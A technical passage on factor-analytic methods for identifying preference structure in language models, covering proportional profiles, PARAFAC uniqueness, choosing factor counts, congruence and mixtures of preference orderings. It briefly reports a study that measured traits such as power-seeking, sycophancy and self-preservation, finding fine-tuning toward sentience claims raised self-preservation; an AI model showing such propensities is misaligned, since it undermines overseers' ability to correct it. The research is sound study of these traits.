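Like the multi-study model, the second method needs a covariance matrix for each context. It assumes that the loadings stay fixed while the variances of the factors change:

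$$\Sigma_c = \Lambda D_c \Lambda^{\top} + \Psi_c$$

Here $D_c$ is a diagonal matrix of factor variances. The multi-study model set the variances of the shared factors to one in every context. Letting those variances differ makes it possible to find the axes.

Suppose many models rate maths and writing tasks, and the two factors are uncorrelated with variance one in the first context. Their covariance matrix is then the identity, which no rotation changes, so the first context alone cannot determine the rotation angle.

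In a second context, a prompt about literary prizes makes the models differ much more in their taste for writing, so the variances are 1 and 4. Turn the axes by an angle $\theta$, taking $f_A\cos\theta + f_B\sin\theta$ and $f_A\sin\theta - f_B\cos\theta$ as the new factors. Their covariance in the second context is

$$(1-4)\sin\theta\cos\theta = -1.5\sin 2\theta$$

This is zero only when $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and such a rotation only swaps the factors or changes their signs. If the factors are required to be uncorrelated in both contexts, the axes must be maths and writing. At 45 degrees, the general factor and the contrast would each have variance 2.5 and correlate at −0.6.

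If the variances in the second context are 4 and 4, the bracket becomes $4 - 4$ and the covariance is zero at every angle, so the second context doesn't help fix the axes. It helps only when the factors' variances change by different ratios from the first context to the second.

The (4, 4) case is easy to produce by accident. Halving the sampling temperature doubles the fitted utilities and so quadruples every factor's variance. Variances could therefore change greatly between contexts without providing any information about the axes.

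The method can identify the axes without identifying which factor is stable. In the (1, 4) example, the maths factor has a ratio of 1, meaning that its variance did not change. If the analyst halves the second context's utilities, the axes stay the same, but the variances there become 0.25 and 1, and writing becomes the factor whose variance did not change. So a ratio of 1 does not show that a factor is the core.

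If we add a third factor, such as a taste for coding, and the ratios are 1 for maths, 1 for coding and 4 for writing, the data fix the writing axis, but any two perpendicular axes in the plane containing maths and coding fit equally well. The method separates factors by differences in how they change, so it cannot separate two preferences that both stay the same, even though a preference core would most plausibly contain preferences of this kind.

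Small differences in the ratios are hard to detect. The table shows how strongly the general factor and the contrast would correlate in the second context, and the 95% interval around a correlation of that size with 40 independent models:

| Variances in the second context | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | −0.60 | −0.77 to −0.35 |
| 1 and 1.5 | −0.20 | −0.48 to 0.12 |
| 4 and 4 | 0 | −0.31 to 0.31 |

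With 40 models, an analyst could rule out the 45-degree turn when one variance quadruples, but not when it rises by half. A correlation of −0.20 would be two standard errors from zero only with about 100 models. These figures assume that the analyst knows the factor scores exactly, so real studies would need more models.

### From Cattell's rats to PARAFAC

The idea comes from the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who compared seven ways of choosing a rotation in *"Parallel Proportional Profiles" and other Principles for Determining the Choice of Factors* (1944) and considered this one the most fundamental. He reasoned that if a factor is a real influence, a change in circumstances should raise or lower all its loadings in the same proportion. The loadings of an arbitrary mixture of two influences would not change in proportion, because the two influences would change by different amounts.

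Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC Procedure*, quotes Cattell's objection that finding the same factors in two similar samples was "an empty challenge", since many rotations would match in both. Cattell wanted the second study to deliberately change the factors' influence. His objection also applies to Contreras's matching halves.

Cattell's own attempt with real data went badly. The study varied food deprivation more in one group of rats and water deprivation more in the other, to try to recover hunger and thirst as factors. Cattell doubted that proportional profiles had given a meaningful solution, while rotating to simple loadings gave recognisable drives. His procedure could find only uncorrelated factors, and Harshman notes that using correlations also caused problems.

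Standardising the items separately in each context stops their loadings from changing in proportion. For example, two items might have variance one and loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 in one context. If the factor's variance quadruples in another context while the error variances stay the same, both loadings double on the original scale, to 1.6 and 0.8. Standardising the items again changes these loadings to 0.94 and 0.66, which are 17% and 64% above their values in the first context. Anyone applying the method to language models should therefore analyse covariances rather than correlations.

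Harshman turned Cattell's rule into a model called PARAFAC, short for parallel factor analysis. It uses a three-way array in which the same models rate the same items in every context. Leaving out means and errors, the response of model $i$ to item $j$ in context $c$ is

$$x_{ijc} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_{jk}\, f_{ik}\, d_{ck}$$

The new term $d_{ck}$ is the weight of factor $k$ in context $c$. It multiplies that factor's contribution for every model and item. With only one context, the weights can be absorbed into the scores, and the factors can again be rotated freely.

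Robert Jennrich proved that this model can have a unique solution when there are as many contexts as factors. Harshman (1972), in *Determination and Proof of Minimum Uniqueness Conditions for PARAFAC1*, showed that two contexts can be enough for any number of factors. The loadings and the scores must each be linearly independent, and every factor must change by a different ratio between the two contexts. In the proof, a new factor can contain an old one only if both change by the same ratio, so it can mix two old factors only if those two share a ratio. Factors that share a ratio stay mixed with each other while the rest remain fixed, as in the example with maths, coding and writing.

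### Kruskal's condition

The mathematician Joseph Kruskal published a more general condition in 1977. It uses the *k-rank* of a table, which is the largest number $k$ such that every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent. Let $k_\Lambda$, $k_F$ and $k_D$ be the k-ranks of the tables of loadings, scores and context weights, each with one column per factor. The solution is unique, apart from the order and scale of the factors, if

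$$k_\Lambda + k_F + k_D \ge 2K + 2$$

With two factors, the right-hand side is 6, so all three k-ranks must be 2. The weights are the square roots of the variances, so variances of 1 and 4 in the second context give weights of 1 and 2. The columns of weights are then (1, 1) for maths and (1, 2) for writing, which are linearly independent. If both variances were 4, both columns would be (1, 2), their k-rank would fall to 1, and the three k-ranks would add up to at most 5, which is less than the required 6.

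ten Berge and Sidiropoulos (2002), in *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC*, prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient for three factors, as Kruskal's work had already established for two. With four or more, some solutions are unique even though they fail it. But no solution with two or more factors is unique if two columns in any of the three tables are proportional.

The condition is easy to meet on paper. For Trhlik and colleagues' array of 5 models, 50 outcomes and 5 contexts, the k-ranks with eight factors could be as high as 5, 8 and 5, which add up to the required 18. In principle, then, data from only five models could determine up to eight factors that cannot be rotated. But this result leaves out noise and depends on the three-way formula being true. The condition does not apply to Gilg and colleagues' table of one model's utilities under sixteen prompts, because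 the table has only two ways. Repeating each persona prompt in several languages would add a third.

The formula requires each context to multiply every model's score on a factor by the same number, so the models' ranking on that factor can only stay the same or reverse completely. In Plisiecki and colleagues' data, the ranking was partly reshuffled between prompts. A single PARAFAC factor with little noise could not produce this pattern, but it may come from a mix of several factors whose weights changed.

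Fitting the covariance matrices avoids this requirement because the fit does not depend on which model has which score. But it requires the factors to be uncorrelated in every context, whereas PARAFAC fitted to the responses allows them to correlate.

### When a persona changes more than the variances

A persona prompt might make models that like maths also like writing. Suppose the maths and writing factors each have variance one in both contexts, but their correlation rises from zero in the first context to 0.5 in the second. The axes that are uncorrelated in both contexts are then the general factor (maths plus writing), whose variance is 1.5 times as large in the second context, and the contrast (maths minus writing), whose variance is half as large. The covariance method would report a general factor and fit the data perfectly, even though the original factors were maths and writing.

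With only two contexts, this error cannot show up in the fit. A change of axes can always make two factor covariance matrices diagonal at the same time, provided that neither is degenerate. A third context can expose it. Let the variances there be 1 and 4 with no correlation:

| Contexts compared | Factors that the method returns |
|---|---|
| First and second | General factor and contrast |
| First and third | Maths and writing |

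No set of axes is uncorrelated in all three contexts, so a joint analysis cannot fit all three exactly. Analyzing the contexts two at a time gives contradictory answers, because each pair of contexts yields different axes.

Harshman's later model relaxes the assumption. Harshman (1972), in *PARAFAC2*, replaces $D_c$ with a product that lets factors correlate, as long as the correlation is the same in every context:

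$$\Sigma_c = \Lambda S_c W S_c \Lambda^{\top} + \Psi_c$$

The diagonal matrix $S_c$ contains the factors' weights in context $c$, and $W$ contains correlations common to all contexts. This model would allow a constant correlation between the tastes for maths and writing, but it needs more than two contexts. Harshman had no proof of uniqueness at the time and relied on computer experiments with artificial data. He noted that more general models, which let the correlations change between contexts, do not have unique solutions. An analyst who suspects that personas alter the correlations therefore cannot simply let them vary in the model and still get unique axes.

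Changed loadings are sometimes easier to spot. Suppose three writing tasks each load 0.8 on the writing factor, so each pair has covariance 0.64. If a persona lowers the third task's loading to 0.4, the covariance between the first two stays at 0.64, while the other two fall to 0.32. A change in the factor's variance would have multiplied all three covariances by the same number. With only two writing tasks, there is a single covariance, and a drop from 0.64 to 0.32 could come from either a lower loading or a halved factor variance.

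Other changes in loadings look like changes in the correlation between factors. If a persona makes the maths factor raise the ratings of writing tasks in proportion to their usual loadings on the writing factor, the covariances are the same as if the loadings had stayed fixed and the two factors had begun to correlate. More items would not distinguish these explanations, although further contexts could still show that no single set of axes fits them all.

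The covariance version of PARAFAC cannot detect a complete reversal of a factor, because the reversal leaves the covariances unchanged, as it did the uncentred matrix. If a villain prompt turns every model's dislike of harmful tasks into an equally strong liking, PARAFAC fitted to the responses gives that factor a negative weight in that context. Harshman points out that in the covariance version, a negative estimate of a factor's variance indicates that the model is wrong.

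Harshman and Lundy recommend splitting the sample in half and checking that both halves give the same axes. This check is more informative here than for an ordinary rotation, because no additional rule chooses the angle. If the variance ratios were equal, sampling error would determine the axes and the halves would usually disagree. But a real change in correlation would appear in both halves and produce the same wrong axes twice. Harshman and Lundy also suggest analysing different conditions separately, which for language models could mean fitting one set of personas and then another. Each set would need at least two contexts in which the factors change by different ratios.

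## How many factors to retain, and what happens to the first one

Every method for fixing the axes requires the analyst to choose the number of factors first, and that choice can determine whether a general factor appears in the results.

### Nested components and rotated factors

Unrotated principal components are nested. The software extracts them one at a time, so keeping a second component does not change the first. Rotated solutions lack this property because rotation divides the variance of all the retained directions among new axes. If a second direction is retained, the first axis can rotate towards it.

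In the example with two maths tasks and two writing tasks, let the covariance between each maths task and each writing task be 0.05. The loadings are then:

| Factors kept | Factor | Maths tasks | Writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | General | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Two, unrotated | General | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| | Contrast | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| Two, after varimax | Maths | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| | Writing | 0.03 | 0.80 |

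Keeping one factor suggests a preference that raises all four tasks equally, while keeping two and applying varimax suggests separate preferences for maths and writing. The general factor still lies in the space spanned by the two factors, but it no longer appears in the loadings that researchers use to name them.

These figures assume that each task's error variance is fixed at 0.36. Factor-analysis programs usually estimate the error variances too, in which case even unrotated factors may not be nested. A common method, minimum residuals, chooses the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between different tasks. With one factor, it gives loadings of 0.79 on one pair of tasks and 0.13 on the other, and the fit is equally good whichever pair gets the high loadings. So the general factor can be missing from a one-factor solution as well.

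### Parallel analysis

The psychologist John Horn proposed the most widely recommended rule for choosing the number of factors in 1965. Parallel analysis compares the real table with random tables of the same size:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the items' correlation matrix, largest first. They add up to the number of items, and with unlimited data on unrelated items they would all equal 1.
2. Make a random table with the same numbers of rows and columns, either by drawing random numbers or by shuffling each column of the real table separately.
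3. Compute the eigenvalues of the random table. Repeat this many times and record the average, or the 95th percentile, for the largest eigenvalue, the second largest and so on.
4. Starting with the largest, keep factors for as long as the real eigenvalue exceeds its random counterpart.

For the four tasks, the eigenvalues are 1.74, 1.54, 0.36 and 0.36. With 400 independent contexts, the two largest eigenvalues from random data would average about 1.1 and 1.0, so parallel analysis correctly keeps two factors. Varimax then removes the general factor.

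The random tables matter most when there are few rows, because unrelated columns can then look strongly related by chance. With $P$ unrelated items and $N$ independent rows, the largest eigenvalue is roughly

$$\left(1+\sqrt{P/N}\right)^2$$

For sixteen prompts and 500 tasks, the size of Gilg and colleagues' table, the largest eigenvalue of the task correlation matrix would be about 43 even if the model's utilities for different tasks were unrelated. The first component could therefore explain nearly 9% of the variance by chance.

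Parallel analysis can also miss a real factor when the first one is very strong, which matters for anyone who expects a strong preference core. Suppose six tasks correlate at 0.80 within the same kind (maths or writing) and at 0.65 between kinds. The eigenvalues are 4.55, 0.65 and four of 0.20. The difference between maths and writing is real, since 0.65 is well above 0.20. But the second eigenvalue from random data stays above 1 however many rows there are, so the rule always stops at one factor. This happens because the eigenvalues must sum to 6, and the general factor accounts for most of that. Some versions reduce the problem by excluding the items' error variances.

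### What too few and too many factors do

When an analyst keeps too few factors, those that remain can each mix several influences. Suppose 20 maths tasks and 5 writing tasks all load 0.60 on a general factor, and each kind of task also loads 0.40 on its own factor. If the analyst keeps only one factor, again with the error variances held at their true values, the maths tasks load 0.72 on it and the writing tasks 0.56. The model's core preferences would seem to favour maths, but only because the study included more maths tasks.

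Retaining too many factors causes the opposite problem. The extra factors pick up chance correlations or groups of similarly worded items, and rotation can then move loadings from the broad factor to these narrow ones. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* reports a narrow factor in Claude's simulated student answers, with only two items loading strongly on it, one about liking what the class teaches and one about finding it interesting. The factor could reflect a real distinction between interest and other reasons for learning, or the two items could just be different wordings of the same question.

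The first factor can also shrink when the number of factors stays the same. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed language models' scores on 19 benchmark tasks. Parallel analysis suggested five factors for the raw scores and six after removing the part of each score that language model size predicted. Kearns kept five throughout. In an ordinary factor model, the first factor accounted for 72% of the explained variance. In a factor model that passed the scores through a logistic curve and let language model size influence the factors, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

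Kearns argues that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size. But using the logistic curve without model size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the change of scale seems to be the main reason the first factor stopped dominating. Preference studies face a similar choice of scale, because they can factor-analyse either choice proportions or the utilities fitted to them, and the relation between the two is nonlinear. A researcher who reports a dominant factor in one should check whether it also dominates in the other.

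### Nineteen factors or five

Contreras preregistered a plan to choose the number of factors by parallel analysis. This gave 19 factors, but Contreras judged that most were small ones produced by the measurement method, and instead compared solutions with five to nine factors on fit, replication and ease of interpretation.

The five-factor solution kept 100 of the 240 items, more than any other solution, and its factors replicated most closely in the other half of the runs. In the six-factor solution, only two of the seven items on the extra factor clearly supported its label. These are reasonable grounds for preferring five factors to six or more. But five was the smallest number compared, so three or four might have done better.

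The repeated runs may help explain the 19 factors. The table's 375 rows came from only 25 models, each run fifteen times. Suppose the items were completely unrelated across models and each model gave the same answers in every run. The table would then have only 25 distinct rows, and so at most 24 nonzero eigenvalues. These would average at least 10, because the eigenvalues sum to 240. If the random tables had 375 independent rows, their largest eigenvalue would be only about 3.2. Parallel analysis would therefore keep all 24 factors, even though no factor existed.

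Random tables with 25 rows would give a much more suitable threshold of about 17 for the first factor. Weighting each row by 1/15 does not solve the problem, because equal weights leave the correlation matrix unchanged. The real runs did vary, so the effect would have been weaker than in this extreme case. Parallel analysis still needs random tables that reproduce the repetition in the data, for example by shuffling whole models rather than individual rows.

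The largest of the five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, does not dominate the others. It accounts for 8.0% of the item variance, against 7.8% for the next factor, deference. Its items came from 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour the questionnaire covered. Both percentages were calculated after rotation, which tends to even out the factors, so they do not show how large the first unrotated factor was.

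### How the rows and the model change the number

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) used altered versions of a model as the rows. The researchers tried to strengthen one trait at a time, such as power-seeking or agreeableness, and measured the change in 23 others. They used four methods: a system prompt, eight worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, although not every method was available for every model. Another language model scored the answers.

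The factor analysis covered 19 of the traits and used 73 to 89 rows for each model. Parallel analysis suggested three factors for each Qwen model and four for Nemotron, and the researchers kept three for all of them:

| Factor | Traits with high loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk affinity, power-seeking, sycophancy |
| 2 | agreeableness and caring about the user, against punitiveness |
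| 3 | honesty and humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics |

Parallel analysis of only the fine-tuning runs that strengthened a trait suggested one or two factors. That analysis had only 14 to 18 rows per model, so the result does not show that fine-tuning changes models in fewer ways. With 19 traits, the largest eigenvalue from random data is roughly 2 for 80 rows and more than 4 for 16, which makes real factors much harder to detect in the smaller table. An earlier version of the dataset, with a partly different set of traits, gave six factors.

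Hunter and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each method before the factor analysis, which limits what can be concluded about a core because it removed any change that all the runs shared. For fine-tuning, this shared change was substantial. A new run's effect on a trait correlated at 0.58 with the average effect of other runs on that trait, whichever trait the new run had targeted.

The three factors also leave out most of the variation in self-preservation. Its strongest average loading was −0.07, although fine-tuning to claim sentience raised self-preservation in all three models. The three factors alone would therefore miss a trait that matters for safety. Additional factors might capture it, but parallel analysis gives little support for retaining more in the two Qwen models.

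The number can also vary between models that answer the same questions. For the learning questionnaire in *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, each of the five language models had to answer as 1,000 different students. After cleaning, between 606 and 984 students per model remained. Parallel analysis gave these results:

| Model | Factors suggested |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 |
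| Mistral Large | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 6 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 7 |

The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, did not settle the number of factors for four of the models, even when up to ten were allowed. For GPT-4o, it ranked seven factors first and six second. The researchers chose six because parallel analysis had suggested that number and it was closer to the five factors in the theory behind the questionnaire.

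These tables are much longer than those in the other two studies, so a shortage of rows is a less likely explanation. But the students may not have been independent, since some had identical names and demographic details and the researchers had to use the order of the questions to tell them apart. The factors also describe differences among the students each model imagined, which need not resemble the model's own preferences. For Gemini and Claude, three of the theory's five traits merged into one broad factor, so even a large general factor may reflect only how a model imagines people.

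### Congruence and alignment

Researchers often defend their choice of number by showing that the same factors appear in another sample. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient. For loadings $x_j$ and $y_j$ of the same items on two factors, it is

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2\,\sum_j y_j^2}}$$

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine similarity between the loadings of two factors. It runs from −1 to 1, and by convention 0.85 indicates a fair match and 0.95 an equivalent factor.

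The congruence coefficient does not subtract the average loading, so any two factors with positive loadings on every item will look similar. Suppose one factor loads 0.70 on two maths tasks and 0.55 on two writing tasks, and another does the reverse. Their congruence is 0.97, although the ordinary correlation between their loadings is −1. High congruence between two general factors is therefore weak evidence that they load most heavily on the same items.

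Since factors can rotate freely, researchers often align two solutions before comparing them. Given loading tables $A$ and $B$, Procrustes alignment finds the rotation $R$ that makes $AR$ as close as possible to $B$ in squared error. If the singular value decomposition of $A^{\top}B$ is $UDV^{\top}$, then $R = UV^{\top}$.

Alignment is a sensible way to check whether two solutions have the same factor space, but it removes the difference that matters when researchers disagree about which factor is the core. In the original four-task example, the maths factor and the general factor have a congruence of 0.71. If an analyst aligns the solution with maths and writing factors to the one with general and contrast factors, both congruences become 1.

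Alignment can also create agreement between unrelated solutions, because it picks the rotation that makes them most alike. Suppose the factors in each table have loadings at right angles to each other, with equal sums of squares, and the two tables point in random directions. With $K$ factors and $P$ items, the average congruence after alignment is then at most about $\sqrt{K/P}$:

| Items | Factors | Upper limit for chance agreement |
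|---|---|---|
| 240 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 19 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 19 | 10 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

Keeping more factors makes them easier to replicate by alignment. With as many factors as items, alignment makes any two solutions of this kind match perfectly.

Contreras tested whether the five factors depended on any one developer. The 25 models came from 17 developers, so Contreras repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer's models each time, and rotated each result to align it with the full solution before comparing them. The median congruence of the worst-matching factor was 0.981. With 240 items, alignment alone could not produce such a high value.

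Thirteen developers contributed only one model each, so the 13 repeats that left them out still used 24 of the 25 models. Leaving out OpenAI's four models reduced the congruence of the verbosity factor to 0.611. The test is good evidence that most of the factor space does not depend on a single developer, but it doesn't show that the original rotation rule would have chosen the same axes each time.

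Hunter and colleagues paired the factors from each model with the most similar ones from the other two, ignoring sign, and found congruences of at least 0.92. As a baseline, they shuffled each trait's column separately and calculated the same statistic. The 95th percentile for the shuffled data was 0.58, far below the observed congruences. It is still far above zero, partly because pairing the most similar factors favours agreement.

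This is strong evidence that the three models have related patterns, but weaker evidence about why, because they share most of their training examples and test questions, and one is the base version of another. The baseline also cannot show that three is the right number of factors or that varimax found the right axes, because shuffling removes all the relations between traits.

Even a factor that replicates well may not measure what its name suggests. Contreras compared the models' descriptions of themselves with 151 people's ratings of their actual replies and found an average correlation of 0.09 over the five factors. When the models chose between responses to short scenarios instead of rating statements, their rankings on the same kinds of behaviour were unrelated to their rankings from the ratings, with an average correlation of −0.07. The five factors are stable within one questionnaire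 format but don't amount to a core that holds across contexts.

### Several orderings in one model

The studies above give each row one list of scores and treat much of the variation between repeated answers as noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a single model can switch between several internally consistent orderings of the same items. If so, fitting one utility per item would average these orderings, and extracting more factors across contexts would not separate them.

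They gave seven open-weight models four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from Moral Machine, an earlier study of human choices. Each model saw every pair in both orders and with four prompt wordings, and random letters labeled the options.

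Their first test concerns *strong stochastic transitivity*. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$. If $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half, the condition requires

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk})$$

A model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time if its choices come from one set of utilities and every item has independent noise with the same distribution.

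The researchers averaged the shortfalls from this condition over sets of three items. To estimate how large a shortfall sampling error could produce, they fitted a curve in which the probability of choosing an item depended only on the difference between its overall win rate and the other item's. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from that curve and computed the shortfall in each. The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones, even when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately, but the excess was sometimes tiny. Its median over those combinations ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 on Moral Machine.

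The test rejects a single ordering with equal noise, but a single ordering can also have unequal noise. Suppose three items have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 in a Thurstonian model, with noise variances of 4, 0.125 and 0.125. The model chooses the first over the second 60% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third only 69% of the time. This violates strong transitivity, although there is only one ordering. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise variance differ between outcomes, so such a violation does not rule out their model.

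Cycles are better evidence against a single ordering. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A Thurstonian model cannot produce such a cycle, because the item with the higher utility wins more than half of the comparisons whatever the noise variances are.

### The mixture model

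To represent several orderings, Chawla and colleagues combined up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own utilities $\theta_k$. For each choice, the language model is assumed to pick ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then tosses a fair coin with probability $\alpha_k$ and otherwise follows the ordering:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

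They summarised the weights as an effective number of components, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k)$. Two equally common orderings give 2, while weights of 90% and 10% give 1.38. The table shows the estimates, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
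| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The number of components depends on the task as well as the model. Gemma 4 has one component for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes. Along its moral component, the model spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. This component resembles the largest one in the human answers, which had a weight of 59%. The human answers also had a second component, with a weight of 26%, along which people protected doctors and executives.

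An extra component does not necessarily represent a second set of values. Four of the seven models have at least two components for city populations, even though these have only one correct order. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver third in two components and 41st in its most common one. The researchers call this structured confusion. Similar confusion could also affect answers about values, where there is no correct order to reveal it.

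Several orderings do not explain every violation of transitivity, either. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, including Gemma 4 on Moral Machine, the choices fail the transitivity test even though the effective number is 1.00. Something else, such as unequal noise, must cause at least some of these violations.

The largest estimates of the number of components are the least certain. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five. The correlation between estimated and true utilities fell from 1.00 with one true component to 0.95 with five, with most of the error in the rarer components. The method also failed when coin tosses dominated the choices, or when there were many components with similar utilities. DeepSeek's 4.89 and OLMo's 4.86 are close to the allowed maximum of five, so they are better read as "many components"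 than as exact counts.

On held-out pairs of items, the mixture predicted choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases. The gains were largest for Moral Machine and half-lives. These results are good evidence that one ordering with equal noise is too simple, but not that the extra flexibility represents separate orderings.

Switching between preference orderings can look like a factor. Suppose a model has two orderings, and prompts change only how often it uses each. Its choice probabilities under every prompt are then a weighted average of the same two sets of probabilities. A factor analysis of these probabilities, with prompts as rows, would find exactly one factor, whose score is the share of choices that follow the first ordering. An analyst would probably read a middling score as a moderate preference, even though the model is switching between two opposed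 orderings. With $K$ orderings there would be at most $K-1$ factors.

### Several orderings or correlated noise

Chawla and colleagues point out that their analysis cannot distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. The likelihood of their model depends only on how often each item beat each other item, and these totals do not show which choices came from the same ordering.

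Suppose a model uses three orderings equally often: A above B above C, B above C above A, and C above A above B. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. A model with no orderings, which makes each of these choices independently with probability two-thirds, would produce the same rates, so repeating the single comparisons would never distinguish the two models.

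Asking for all three comparisons in one conversation could distinguish a model that uses one ordering throughout each conversation from one that makes each choice independently. Independent choices would form a cycle in a third of conversations (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other), while a single ordering would never produce one. A lack of cycles would be weaker evidence than their presence, because a model that can see its earlier answers may avoid contradicting them.
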